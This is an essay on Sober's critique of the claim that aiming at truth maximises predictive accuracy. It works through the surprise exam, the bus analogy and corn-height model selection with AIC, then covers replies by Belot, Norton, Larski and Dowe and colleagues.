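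Friday, the least surprising day, can't have a probability of zero. In *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, Kim and Vasudevan prove that no student can coherently be certain of getting a surprise exam, meaning one on a day when the student expects not to get it. Certainty of a surprise would require Friday to have a probability of zero. An exam on Thursday would then be certain if there had been none before, so Thursday would need a probability of zero too, and so on back to Monday. The backward induction therefore shows that a surprise can't be guaranteed. It doesn't rule out a high probability of surprise, which is all a teacher needs for most purposes.

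### Objections to the game-theoretic treatment

Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla think Sober's solution is basically correct, but they find his distinction between prudential and evidential prediction confusing and think a simpler analysis can do without it. They also find a further mistake at the end of the students' argument. If no exam could be a surprise, then either there will be no exam or it won't be a surprise, and the students have no good reason to conclude that there will be no exam. Dietzfelbinger (2026), in *Dismantling the Surprise Test “Paradox”*, similarly holds that the students derive a contradiction from the announcement and misread it as a proof that there can't be a test. This is compatible with Sober's criticism, since an argument can contain two mistakes.

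One might also object that the game poses a different problem. The teacher said that the exam would be a surprise, but in the game she can only make a surprise more or less likely. Chow warns that a formal version of a paradox can evade it instead of resolving it. He adds that several versions may capture the puzzle reasonably well, in which case it is a mistake to look for a single resolution. The contributor to the online discussion similarly objects that the students' argument concerns what they can deduce from the announcement and does not require teacher and students to take each other to be rational players.

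These doubts about whether game theory resolves the whole puzzle are reasonable, since a table of payoffs may not show a logician which of the students' premises is false. But (*) is advice about how to pursue a goal, so the relevant question is what a teacher who wants to surprise the students should do, and the game and the entropy calculation answer that question.

Wells, in *No Surprises*, agrees that the argument breaks down immediately, but he attributes the appeal of its opening to the base rate fallacy, the common mistake of ignoring how probable something was to begin with when judging it in light of new information. If he is right, people may accept the step about Friday without relying on (*), and Sober is wrong that the principle explains why people make the mistake in the argument. The example would still count against (*), because a teacher who followed the principle would do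 badly whatever leads other people to make the same mistake.

### How the exam differs from the bus

The rider who looks for the bus to Fred's door will probably miss it and end up far away. The teacher, however, can give the exam on Monday if she chooses, so the probability of success, which (*) leaves out in the bus case, is 1 for her attempt at T.

The problem is that her policy changes what the students expect. Suppose they think Monday has probability q, while she gives it probability p. The average surprise over the two days is then −p log q. If q stays at 1/e whatever she does, this is simply p, so she should make Monday certain, which gives an average surprise of 1, compared with 0.37 under the best plan that the students know about. Following (*) therefore works for her as long as she can keep her policy secret. Once the students can work it out, q equals p, the average becomes −p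 log p, and making Monday certain produces no surprise. Secrecy would make no difference to the bus rider, because the location of the stops doesn't depend on what anyone expects.

Kim and Vasudevan note that any announced prediction of surprise has this feature. If a friend tells you that the end of a detective story will surprise you, whether he is right depends partly on whom you suspect after hearing him.

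A defender of (*) could use this to deny that the exam is a counterexample. If the teacher is certain to choose Monday, a Monday exam surprises nobody, so T doesn't maximise A and the if-clause is false. But under her best plan the if-clause is true, because a Monday exam has a surprise of 1 and a Tuesday exam has none. She still shouldn't try to make Monday more likely, because T's advantage over the alternative shrinks as she pursues T harder, and (*) doesn't account for this.

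The two examples therefore work differently, although in both (*) is an illegitimate step from a ranking of outcomes to a ranking of policies. The bus is the closer analogy for the dispute about science, because trying to estimate the mean height of a field of corn doesn't change it. If aiming at the truth is a poor way to make predictions about the corn, the reason must be how likely we are to miss and how bad a miss would be.

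## A false model that predicts better than a true one

The case on which Sober relies most comes from routine statistics. A researcher has two large populations of corn and wants to know whether they have the same mean height. She measures some plants from each and considers two models, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true means:

(Null) μ₁ = μ₂

(Diff) μ₁ ≠ μ₂

The usual procedure is a significance test. She asks how probable it would be, if (Null) were true, for the two sample means to differ by at least as much as they do. If the probability is below a conventional level, usually 5%, she rejects (Null) and accepts (Diff). Otherwise she neither rejects (Null) nor accepts (Diff).

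Sober thinks this procedure makes no sense for someone who only wants to know which model is true, because we know the answer before anyone measures a plant. (Null) is true only if the two means are exactly equal. The mean height of a population depends on its mix of genes and on countless small differences in its surroundings, so the chance that two populations have exactly the same mean is zero. Sober compares it to the chance of dropping a perfectly sharp pin onto a mile-long line and hitting a point chosen in advance. A researcher who comes to believe (Null) therefore believes something she should know to be false. If she only suspends judgement, she still fails to accept (Diff), which is obviously true.

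Her behaviour does make sense if she wants to predict the heights of new plants. Suppose the sample means are 60 and 62 inches. (Null) gives both populations the same mean, and its most likely member, L(Null), puts that mean at 61. The most likely member of (Diff), L(Diff), puts the means at 60 and 62, so it fits the old data better. But if individual plants vary a lot in height, most scientists will expect L(Null) to predict new samples better. They will suspect that L(Diff) *overfits* the data, meaning that it represents an accident of sampling as a lasting difference between the populations.

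### When the false model wins

We can work out when this suspicion is correct. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual heights, the same in both populations, and suppose the researcher knows it. She measures n plants from each population. Let δ be the true difference between the two means. To score a model, we add up its squared errors in estimating the two means and average the total over all the samples she might have drawn. (The new plants have a scatter of their own, but this adds the same amount to the error of both models, so we can ignore it.)

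If she uses (Diff), each estimate is a sample mean, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. The total is

2σ²/n

If she uses (Null), both estimates are the average of all 2n plants. This average has a variance of σ²/2n around the midpoint between μ₁ and μ₂, and the midpoint is δ/2 away from each of them. The expected squared error is therefore σ²/2n + δ²/4 for each population, and the total is

σ²/n + δ²/2

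(Null) has the smaller error when δ²/2 is less than σ²/n, or

δ < √2·σ/√n

Using (Null) adds an error of δ²/2, because a single mean can't be right for two populations that differ, and more measurements don't reduce this error. But it also removes an error of σ²/n, because she estimates one number from all the plants instead of two numbers from half the plants each. This reduction shrinks as n grows, so (Diff) eventually predicts better, but (Null) predicts better when the sample and the true difference are both small.

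Suppose σ is 5 inches and the true difference is 1 inch.

| Plants per population, n | Expected squared error with (Diff) | Expected squared error with (Null) | (Null) wins if the true difference is below | Chance that (Null) does better in a single study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.24 inches | 65% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 inch | 32% |
| 250 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 inches | 2.5% |

The last column shows how often (Null) does better in a single study, which happens when the observed difference is in the wrong direction or is more than twice the true difference. With ten plants from each population, this happens in about two studies in three. With fifty, it happens in about one in three, but (Diff) does so badly in those studies that the two models tie on average.

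If (Null) were true, δ would be zero, and (Null) would have half the expected error of (Diff) at every sample size. Sober points out that a true (Null) can never be the less accurate of the two models, whereas a true (Diff) can.

Sober supports the claim with computer simulations by Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad, which covered true differences of up to 8 inches, a range of variances, and samples of 10, 50 and 250 plants. (Null) predicted better when it was true, but also over a region where it was false, and this region shrank as the samples grew. Sober also reports, without the derivation, an exact solution by Fitelson, on which (Null) is more accurate when the difference is less than 1.34898·σ/√n. This constant is slightly smaller than √2 (about 1.414), but the discrepancy matters only near the boundary. At n = 50, for example, Fitelson's bound is 0.95 inches, so at a true difference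 of 1 inch (Diff) would be slightly more accurate than (Null) instead of equally accurate.

### The corn and the bus

The theorem that nothing predicts better than the truth still holds here. If (Diff) is true, one of its members states the two true means, and no other member of either model is more accurate. So the if-clause of (*) is true when A is predictive accuracy and T is the true hypothesis.

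In Sober's analogy, the members of (Diff) are like the low-numbered buses, one of which goes to Fred's door, and (Null) is like the high-numbered buses, all of which are known to stop short of it. Someone trying to find the true hypothesis has to look in (Diff), because she knows it isn't in (Null). She then estimates the two means separately, and with small samples she can expect her estimates to be further from the true means than if she had used (Null).

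The bus rider had a 10% chance of finding the right bus, but the corn researcher has no chance of finding the exact truth, since a sample mean never exactly equals the true mean. Aiming at T is therefore worthwhile only if the average failure is better than the alternative. Measuring more plants makes the misses smaller, and with enough plants the estimate, though still false, will predict better than (Null).

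### Choosing a model without knowing the true difference

The condition δ < √2·σ/√n is no use to the researcher as it stands, because she doesn't know δ. She knows only the observed difference between the sample means, d. Sober's account of how she can choose relies on a theorem that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It says that an unbiased estimate of a model's predictive accuracy is

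log-likelihood of its likeliest member − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. ("Unbiased" means that the estimate is neither too high nor too low on average.) The rule of choosing the model with the highest score is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC.

(Diff) has one more adjustable parameter than (Null), so its penalty is larger by 1. To find out whether its better fit makes up for this, note that L(Null) is off by d/2 for each sample mean. This adds n(d/2)² to the sum of squared errors in each sample, or nd²/2 in total. For a normal distribution, we divide by 2σ² to get the loss in log-likelihood, which is nd²/(4σ²). So (Diff) has the higher AIC score when

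nd²/(4σ²) > 1

or when d is greater than 2σ/√n.

This threshold for the observed difference is higher than the one for the true difference because the scatter among the plants tends to exaggerate the difference between the samples. On average, d² is δ² + 2σ²/n, so the natural estimate of δ² is d² − 2σ²/n. Putting this estimate into the condition δ² < 2σ²/n gives d² < 4σ²/n, which is the AIC rule again. A significance test at the 5% level has a still higher threshold, about 2.77σ/√n, so a researcher who uses it will keep (Null) in some cases where AIC favours (Diff).

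Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, uses a coin to explain where the penalty of 1 per parameter comes from. An estimate of the coin's bias from a series of tosses fits those tosses better than the true bias does, by an average of 1/2 in log-likelihood, and predicts a fresh series worse, also by an average of 1/2. The estimate's fit to the original tosses therefore overstates its predictive accuracy by an average of 1. With 100 tosses, the model on which the coin is exactly fair has the higher AIC score if the number of heads is between 43 and 57. Outside that range, it is better to estimate the bias.

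Sober's numbers don't illustrate his point well. He imagines samples of ten plants with means of 60 and 62 inches and a variance of 1 within each sample, and says that this would not be especially improbable if (Null) were true. But the standard error of the difference is √(1/10 + 1/10), about 0.45, so the sample means are about 4.5 standard errors apart. If (Null) were true, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand studies. AIC also favours (Diff) by a wide margin, because nd²/(4σ²) is 10.

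The example works if the plants vary more. With a standard deviation of 5 inches, the sample means are only 0.9 standard errors apart and nd²/(4σ²) is 0.4, so both the significance test and AIC leave the researcher with (Null). If she found the same means in samples of 1,000 plants, nd²/(4σ²) would be 40 and she should switch to (Diff). Sober makes this point about sample size. n doesn't appear explicitly in the AIC formula, but it affects the score through the likelihoods.

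Sober uses different figures in his 2023 paper, with 100 plants from each field and sample means of 69 and 65 inches. He doesn't give the spread, but says that (Null) may have the better AIC score. For that to happen with these figures, the standard deviation would have to be more than 20 inches, which seems a lot for plants that average 67. This doesn't affect the main argument, since (Null) does predict better for some combinations of n, σ and δ.

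### Clocks and hot hands

Scientists in other fields also test hypotheses they know to be false. Sober gives a biological example in his 2002 paper. Two species descend from a common ancestor, and each lineage has accumulated changes in its DNA. According to the "molecular clock" hypothesis, the changes occurred at exactly the same rate in both. Because the DNA has millions of sites, this is almost certainly false, and no data will persuade anyone otherwise. Biologists test it anyway and sometimes decline to reject it.

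He also discusses the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that players go through spells in which they are more likely to score. Psychologists who analysed statistics on professional players could not reject the hypothesis that each player's chance of scoring stays constant all season, and they concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion. Sober thinks this was the wrong conclusion, because it is preposterous to suppose that a player's chances never vary. But they may vary in response to so many interacting causes that a coach who tries to track them will predict worse than one who ignores them. The hot hand may therefore be real even if it is useless for prediction.

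### Replies on behalf of truth

A realist might say that nobody takes (Null) literally, and that a researcher who doesn't reject it believes only that the two means are approximately equal, which may well be true. Sober replies that the calculation in a significance test assumes a difference of exactly zero. He also asks how close the means have to be. If they must be within some tiny distance of each other, we still know that the claim is false. If they may be as much as 2 inches apart, researchers should not reject (Null) when two large samples differ by 1 inch, but they do.

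The first half of this dilemma is weaker. Two fields sown with the same seed might well have means within a tenth of an inch of each other, and nobody knows in advance that they don't. The second half applies in principle to any distance, because a large enough sample makes any difference significant. But with a standard deviation of 5 inches, a difference of 0.05 inches becomes significant only with about 77,000 plants from each field. Researchers rarely have samples that large, and those who do may call such a difference significant but trivial. So their practice conflicts less clearly with the looser reading when the distance is small.

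The looser reading also removes what made (Null) useful. Suppose (Null) now means that the means are at most 2 inches apart. If the sample means are 60 and 62, its likeliest member is the hypothesis that the true means are 60 and 62, which is the same as L(Diff). The model has a much better chance of being true, but a researcher who uses it will make the predictions she was trying to avoid.

Scientists may also want the truth but have chosen a bad method of finding it. To test this, Sober suggests explaining his argument to them and seeing whether they start rejecting (Null) regardless of the data. He suspects that they won't. He compares this to a question from a colleague, Haskell Fain, who asked how we know that basketball players are trying to score, and not trying to miss and doing it badly. If we told the players how to miss more often and they ignored the advice, this would be evidence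 that they wanted to score.

Sober admits that the test would not be conclusive, since scientists may just be impatient with philosophers. They may also keep using significance tests because they learned them as students or because journals expect them. But whatever scientists' motives, someone who wants accurate predictions from ten plants per field should use (Null) if the true difference is small enough, and the case against (*) requires only this.

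A person who believes (Diff) might object to the assumption that she has to predict with its likeliest member. (Diff) has other members that are as close to L(Null) as you like, such as the hypothesis that the means are 60.99 and 61.01. She could keep to the true model and shrink the observed difference before making her predictions. If she multiplies it by some number c between 0 and 1, her expected squared error is

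σ²/n + c²σ²/n + (1 − c)²δ²/2

This is the error of (Diff) when c = 1 and of (Null) when c = 0. In the example with ten plants, the best value of c is 1/6, which gives an error of about 2.92, slightly below the 3.0 that she would get with (Null).

So (Null) predicts well because it keeps the researcher from taking the observed difference at face value, not because it is false, and some members of (Diff) would do this even better. Strictly speaking, (Null) predicts better than (Diff) combined with the usual rule for choosing a member. But this doesn't restore (*). The best value of c depends on the true difference, which she doesn't know. Her chance of finding the exact truth is zero whether or not she shrinks the observed difference. She shrinks it because she expects a smaller error.

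### Doubts about AIC

Sober says that his argument doesn't depend on AIC. Statisticians have proposed other criteria with different penalties for complexity, but they agree that a false model can predict better than a true one. The derivation of the two expected errors supports him, since it doesn't use AIC. But the researcher still needs some way to choose between the models, and philosophers have questioned how far Akaike's theorem justifies using AIC.

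Sober lists three conditions for the theorem: Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance between a fitted model and the truth, the new data come from the same source as the old, and, roughly stated, repeated estimates of each parameter follow a normal distribution. He regards the second and third as empirical claims about the problem at hand. If they fail, counting parameters may not be a good guide to accuracy.

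Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, doubts that the theorem shows simplicity to be relevant even when its conditions hold. The theorem concerns large samples, and Belot argues that good long-run behaviour is not enough to make a method good. The natural way to estimate a coin's bias is to use the proportion of heads so far, which is virtually certain to converge to the true bias. Another rule discards every prime-numbered toss and uses the proportion of heads among the rest. It converges to the true bias too, but its estimate depends on the order of heads and tails, while the natural rule's does not. If convergence were enough to make a rule good, and if whatever a good rule takes into account were relevant to the question, the order of the tosses would be both relevant and irrelevant.

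Belot thinks Sober is in the same position because of a method called cross-validation. You leave out one observation, fit the model to the rest, and record the squared error in predicting the one you left out. You repeat this for every observation and choose the model with the smallest total error. You never count parameters, but for a wide class of problems, cross-validation and AIC select the same model once the sample is large enough. So if the long-run success of AIC shows that simplicity is relevant to predictive accuracy, the equal success of cross-validation shows that it isn't. Belot concludes that Sober must either accept that simplicity is both relevant and irrelevant to choosing a model or admit that we don't yet have grounds for saying either. He notes that Sober had already conceded that Akaike's result "by itself, does not suffice" to justify using AIC, since an estimate can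 be right on average and still vary widely from one sample to the next. Sober repeated the concession in 2023, when he wrote that the best available estimator may be biased.

Realists, like instrumentalists, need an argument here. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) points out that realists have to explain, without arguing in a circle, how a preference for simpler theories is connected with truth.

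Belot's criticism is good, but it concerns the relevance of simplicity, and (*) can be false whether or not simplicity is relevant. Cross-validation, for example, can favour (Null). Suppose two samples of ten plants have mean heights of 60 and 62 inches, and each has a sample variance of 25. If we leave out each of the twenty plants in turn and predict its height from the others, the squared errors add up to 556 for (Diff) and 521 for (Null). A researcher who has never heard of AIC would therefore have a reason to predict with (Null), even though she knows it is false.

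Norton raises a different problem. The usual derivation of AIC assumes that the true hypothesis belongs to the model being scored. When models have no members in common, as with (Null) and (Diff), that assumption can hold for at most one of them. So the derivation appears not to cover (Null), the model Sober needs a trustworthy score for.

Statisticians have worked out the extra terms that are needed when the truth lies outside the model, as Norton mentions. In the corn example with σ known, no extra terms are necessary. On average, the AIC score of (Diff) exceeds that of (Null) by

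nδ²/(4σ²) − 1/2

because the average of nd²/(4σ²) is nδ²/(4σ²) + 1/2, and the penalty for the additional parameter is 1. To find how much better (Diff) really is at predicting n new plants from each population, we take the difference between the two expected squared errors, δ²/2 − σ²/n, and multiply it by n/(2σ²). The result is the same expression. So AIC gives an unbiased comparison here even though (Null) is false.

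Norton also argues that philosophers undersell AIC when they justify it by predictive accuracy. If the truth is in the model, the hypothesis that predicts best on average is the true one, so he thinks the justification should refer to truth. In some problems there is nothing left to predict. An archaeologist who has mapped all the bone fragments at a site may want to know whether they came from one source or two, although she will never find another fragment. Truth is the goal in her problem, but this doesn't fit the corn example, where AIC can lead the researcher to choose (Null) even though she knows the truth isn't in it. She may think L(Null) is closer to the truth than L(Diff), but closeness to the truth is a different goal from truth.

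Norton's last complaint is that someone can take a model with two parameters, fix one at the value that best fits the data, and count the result as a one-parameter model. In the corn example, a researcher who has seen sample means of 60 and 62 might propose that the second population is exactly 2 inches taller than the first. This model has one adjustable mean, as (Null) does, but it fits the data as well as L(Diff). With ten plants per sample and a standard deviation of 5, its AIC score beats that of (Null) by 0.4 and that of (Diff) by 1. But it makes the same predictions as L(Diff), so the higher score is spurious. To use AIC properly, the researcher has to know which numbers came from the data, and can't learn this from the formula.

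### Sober's pluralism

A single exception refutes (*), since (*) is a general principle. It does not establish instrumentalism, which is also a general claim. Sober accepts this. If scientists sometimes prefer a false model because they expect it to predict better, truth is not their only ultimate goal, but it may still be one of several.

Sober thinks other kinds of choice also leave the matter open. Scientists often have to choose between two idealised models they know are false, and they prefer the one that predicts better. Someone who cared only about truth would have no reason to prefer either, but someone who cared about both truth and accurate prediction would make the same choice as an instrumentalist. Realists would have a better case if scientists could tell which of two theories was true when both predicted equally well. Many philosophers believe simplicity and unification make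 this possible, but he doesn't.

The corn example also counts against constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories whose claims about observable things are true. Plant heights are observable, so (Diff) meets this standard and (Null) doesn't. A scientist who prefers (Null) is therefore aiming neither at truth in general nor at truth about observables.

Even in the corn example, Sober finds some evidence that scientists have both goals. They judge that (Diff) is true and that (Null) will predict better when the sample means differ only a little. Both judgements rest on ordinary scientific reasoning, and he sees no need to decide further which model to "really" accept. His 2002 paper sums up this position as "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". On this view, we can assess the models (Null) and (Diff) by their accuracy, and ask which of the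 fitted models, L(Null) or L(Diff), is closer to the truth. In 2023 he added that a single scientist may seek truth in one project and accuracy in the next.

He does suggest that the two goals play different roles. We know without looking at any plants that (Null) is false and (Diff) is true, and no sample will change our minds. So when new measurements lead a researcher to switch from (Null) to (Diff), she already knew which model was true and has learned only which one to expect better predictions from.

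## The defence from expected divergence

Larski (2012), in *The problem of model selection and scientific realism*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, argues that Sober's counterexamples are flawed. He agrees with most of what Sober says about the bus. He would take a high-numbered bus too, and he accepts that someone trying to find the right bus would choose differently from someone trying to get close to Fred's house. But he thinks a realist can restore the link between truth and accuracy by refining the goal of finding the truth. When she doesn't know which hypothesis is true, she should try to minimise her expected divergence from the truth, which is her average distance from it across the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

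Fred's door stands for the truth. Larski gives each low-numbered bus the same 10% chance of being the right one. With the distances used earlier, the expected divergence is therefore 9 km for a low-numbered bus and 0.5 km for a high-numbered bus. A rider with the refined goal will therefore take a high-numbered bus, as will a rider who only wants to get close to the house.

From this Larski concludes that the refined goal and the goal of accuracy lead to the same decision. He also draws the bolder conclusion that the bus example now supports (*), because we can arguably think of minimising our distance from the truth as maximising truth. He also thinks that the refinement suits realists, who usually claim that successful theories are approximately true, and that it makes approximate truth something a scientist can act on.

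Larski defends realism differently in the corn example. He suggests that scientists use (Null) as a placeholder for the claim that the difference between the two means is too small to matter. He takes the cut-off, 1.349σ/√n, from Fitelson's solution. Because the cut-off shrinks as the sample grows, it would explain why scientists reject (Null) over a small difference in a large sample. Sober thought no loose reading of (Null) could explain this.

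But Larski is wrong to call Fitelson's bound a confidence interval. A researcher calculates a confidence interval from her data, whereas the bound marks the true differences for which (Null) predicts better, whatever the data turn out to be. The reading also makes the meaning of (Null) depend on the sample size. If the standard deviation is 5 inches, "close enough" is 2.1 inches for a researcher who measures ten plants per field and 0.4 inches for one who measures 250. A claim about two fields shouldn't depend on how many plants somebody measured, but advice about which model to predict with should. So on this reading the scientists are judging (Null) by its accuracy, as Sober said. The argument from expected divergence is a better defence, and it also applies to the corn.

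### Accuracy as a constant minus divergence

As before, let f be the true distribution and g a specific hypothesis, so that

A(g) = A(f) − D(f‖g)

Two kinds of uncertainty can turn the divergence into an expected divergence. The first is about the data. A researcher who fits a model to a sample y ends up with a hypothesis g_y that depends on the sample. Averaging both sides over the samples she might have drawn gives

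E_y[A(g_y)] = A(f) − E_y[D(f‖g_y)]

The left side is the predictive accuracy of the model in Sober's sense. A(f) is the same for every sample and every model, so the model with the highest accuracy is the one with the lowest expected divergence. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy note this equivalence in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* when they describe the goal that Sober and his co-author Malcolm Forster set for science.

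The second kind of uncertainty is about which hypothesis is true. Suppose the candidates are f₁, f₂ and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, and write Aᵢ for accuracy if fᵢ is true. Then

Σ wᵢAᵢ(g) = Σ wᵢAᵢ(fᵢ) − Σ wᵢD(fᵢ‖g)

The first term on the right is now an average of several constants, but it still doesn't contain g, so the g with the least expected divergence again has the greatest expected accuracy.

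The constant is usually unknown, so a researcher can use the identity to rank hypotheses but not to find out how far any of them is from the truth. Larski illustrates this with Daisy, a bus rider who can measure the distance to Fred's house with a tape measure when she gets off. A scientist who has chosen the model with the best AIC score can check how well it predicts, but she can't measure its divergence from the truth, which may be arbitrarily large. Larski concludes that methods such as AIC are neutral on whether successful theories are approximately true. This weakens his suggestion that minimising expected divergence makes approximate truth a workable aim, since a scientist can minimise it among the models she has and still choose one that is far from the truth.

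### Putting the expectation into the goal

A defender might insert the expectation in either of two places in (*). With the expectation in the goal, the principle becomes that if you want to maximise expected A, and T maximises expected A, then the best way to maximise expected A is to try to maximise T.

The bus example no longer refutes this conditional. Boarding a low-numbered bus at random doesn't maximise expected closeness, so the if-clause is false, and bad advice that depends on a false if-clause doesn't count against the conditional.

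The corn counterexample fails in the same way. In the earlier example with ten plants per field, the expected squared errors were 3.0 for (Null) and 5.0 for (Diff). Dividing by 2σ², which is 50, gives expected KL divergences over the data of 0.06 nats for (Null) and 0.10 nats for (Diff). These figures are for predicting one new plant from each field, and the nat is the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural. Fitting the true model, (Diff), therefore doesn't maximise expected accuracy.

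However, this defence depends on how we describe T. "The bus that stops at Fred's door" has an expected distance of zero, because whichever bus that is, it stops at his door. Similarly, "the true member of (Diff)" has an expected divergence of zero. Under these descriptions T does maximise expected A, but trying to find it is still a bad idea.

To exclude them, the defender has to limit T to options that a person can simply choose, such as boarding a low-numbered bus at random or fitting (Diff) to the data. But then T no longer differs from trying for T, and that difference was Sober's whole subject. The principle becomes the claim that if one of your options has the highest expected A, choosing it is the best way to get a high expected A.

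The change also means that a realist who keeps (*) can't use it to show that truth-seekers and accuracy-seekers will choose the same model, the use that made it interesting. Sober reconstructs Nagel's equivalence as combining (*) with the premise that truth maximises accuracy. The corresponding premise is now that fitting the true model maximises expected accuracy, which is false in the example with ten plants.

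### Putting the expectation into the target

Larski inserts the expectation into T instead. The rider now aims at the bus with the least expected distance from the door, rather than at the right bus, and the researcher aims at the model with the least expected divergence from the truth. This gives the right verdict in both cases, since the rider takes a high-numbered bus and the researcher uses (Null).

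The defence could hardly give the wrong answer, because by the identity, minimising expected divergence is the same as maximising expected accuracy, measured on another scale. The new T is therefore A itself, and (*) becomes the claim that if you want to maximise A, then the best way to maximise A is to try to maximise A.

Even this is not quite a tautology, since someone who wants to fall asleep may do better by not trying to. But the exceptions are cases in which trying interferes with the goal, and they have nothing to do with how truth is related to accuracy.

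The surprise exam is a harder case for Larski's version, because there the "constant" in the identity is not constant. In the two-day version, where only a Monday exam has any surprise (−log p, if the students know its probability p), the expected shortfall from a Monday exam is

(1 − p) × (−log p)

The expected distance from T is 0.63 at the teacher's best plan, where p is 1/e, and zero if she makes Monday certain. So a teacher who minimises this distance will make Monday certain and surprise nobody. Minimising it works only if the value of T stays fixed while we compare ways of pursuing it, and here it doesn't. Larski doesn't discuss the exam, and his defence would need a further restriction to cover it.

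### A coin with two possible biases

Sober's bus example includes a safe option, but in other cases we can construct one from the candidates. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and you think the two are equally likely. You have to choose a probability to use in predicting the next toss.

If you choose 0.8 and it is the true bias, your divergence from the truth is zero. If the true bias is 0.2, your divergence is

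0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) = 0.832

The expected divergence over the two hypotheses is half of this, or 0.416, and by symmetry it is the same if you choose 0.2. If you choose 0.5, your divergence is the same whichever bias is the true one:

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

So a value that you know to be false has less than half the expected divergence of either value that might be true.

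| Choice | Chance of being exactly right | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random low-numbered bus | 10% | 9 km |
| High-numbered bus | 0 | 0.5 km |
| Either possible bias for the coin | 50% | 0.416 nats |
| A bias of 0.5 | 0 | 0.193 nats |

Evidence reduces the conflict without removing it. Suppose you toss the coin once and it lands heads. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the bias is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the overall probability of heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Choosing 0.68 has an expected divergence of 0.126, compared with 0.166 for choosing 0.8. After many tosses you will be nearly sure of the true bias, and the best choice will be very close to it. But as long as you have any doubt, the best choice lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, so you know it is not the true bias.

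### Why the mixture has the least expected divergence

The values 0.5 and 0.68 are both averages of the two candidates, weighted by their probabilities. We can show that the best choice always has this form. Let m be the *mixture* of the candidates, the distribution that gives each outcome the probability

m = Σ wᵢfᵢ

For any g, we can split log(fᵢ/g) into log(fᵢ/m) + log(m/g). The expected divergence of g is then

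Σ wᵢD(fᵢ‖g) = Σ wᵢE_fᵢ[log(fᵢ/m)] + Σ wᵢE_fᵢ[log(m/g)]

The first sum on the right is the expected divergence of m. In the second, log(m/g) is the same quantity for every candidate. To average it under each fᵢ and then average the results with the weights wᵢ is to average it under m, so the second sum is just D(m‖g). Therefore

Σ wᵢD(fᵢ‖g) = Σ wᵢD(fᵢ‖m) + D(m‖g)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on g. The second is never negative and is zero only when g is m. So the mixture has the least expected divergence, and any other choice exceeds that minimum by exactly its divergence from the mixture. For the coin, choosing 0.8 instead of 0.5 adds D(0.5‖0.8), which is 0.223, to the minimum of 0.193, giving the 0.416 found above.

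The mixture can itself be one of the candidates. If the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the mixture is 0.5, and you would choose it even though it is only one-third likely to be true. You would still choose 0.5 if its probability were only 0.1 and the other two had 0.45 each, although it would then be the candidate least likely to be true.

The mixture may not even be a distribution the coin could have. Suppose you have to predict two tosses together, and the bias is again 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The mixture gives two heads a probability of ½(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.34, two tails the same, and each of the mixed results 0.16. No coin with a fixed bias and independent tosses has these probabilities. The two tosses match more often than a fair coin's would, because the first is evidence about the bias and so about the second. The expected divergence of this forecast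 is 0.319, which is lower than the 0.385 for a fixed bias of 0.5.

### Prediction and inference

Dowe and colleagues, who aim to defend Bayesian statistics against Forster and Sober, call the same rule the minimum expected KL distance estimator. As they describe it, you use the probabilities of the hypotheses after seeing the data to choose the distribution with the least expected divergence from the truth. Statisticians call the result the predictive distribution. Dowe and colleagues say that, on Forster's view, the goal of science is to find this estimate.

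But they treat it as a rule for prediction rather than inference, by which they mean working out which source the data came from. They illustrate the difference with a problem that the statisticians Neyman and Scott published in 1948. Suppose you weigh each of a very large number of stones twice on the same scale. The stones have different weights, and the scale's errors have an unknown variance σ².

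The method of maximum likelihood, on which AIC relies, gives an estimate of σ² that converges to σ²/2 as the number of stones grows. The estimate is too low because the method measures each pair of readings from their own average, which is closer to them than the stone's true weight is. Minimising expected KL divergence gives 3σ²/2. Minimum message length, the method that Dowe and colleagues favour, converges to σ² itself. It selects the theory that minimises the total length of a message stating the theory and the data encoded with its help.

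We can see where 3σ²/2 comes from by thinking about a third weighing. You would predict it with the average of the first two, and that average has an expected squared error of σ²/2. The third reading has an error of its own with variance σ². If you forecast it with a normal distribution of variance v, your expected divergence is

½[log(v/σ²) + 3σ²/(2v) − 1]

The expected divergence is lowest when v is 3σ²/2, at 0.203. If you use the scale's true variance, σ², it is 0.250. With enough stones you can learn σ² as precisely as you like, but predicting with 1.5 times that variance still gives a lower expected divergence.

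This case is more awkward for Larski than the bus case. The rider takes the wrong bus because she can't tell which one is right. Here you know the true variance, but using it would still make your predictions less accurate because you remain uncertain about the weight of each stone.

Dowe and colleagues also give an everyday example. A cold front has a 40% chance of arriving early tomorrow. If it does, the maximum temperature will be 20°C, and otherwise 30°C. They say that if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, you should predict 26°C, although you are almost certain that this will be wrong. If getting the right answer matters more, you should predict 30°C.

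The arithmetic doesn't quite fit the description. The expected distance from the right answer is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.8 degrees, if you predict 26°C, but only 4 degrees if you predict 30°C. The average, 26°C, is the best prediction if you minimise expected squared error, which is 24 for 26°C and 40 for 30°C. The correction matters for Larski, who speaks of minimising "the divergence" without saying which measure a realist should use when she estimates a quantity. The choice of measure can determine whether she picks a value that may be true or one that she knows to be false.

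A defender might reply that nobody who uses the mixture believes anything false. Someone who correctly believes that the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8 can be 0.5 confident that the next toss will land heads without believing that the coin is fair. Similarly, 3σ²/2 is the correct variance for the gap between a third weighing and the average of the first two, and someone can use it without being mistaken about the scale.

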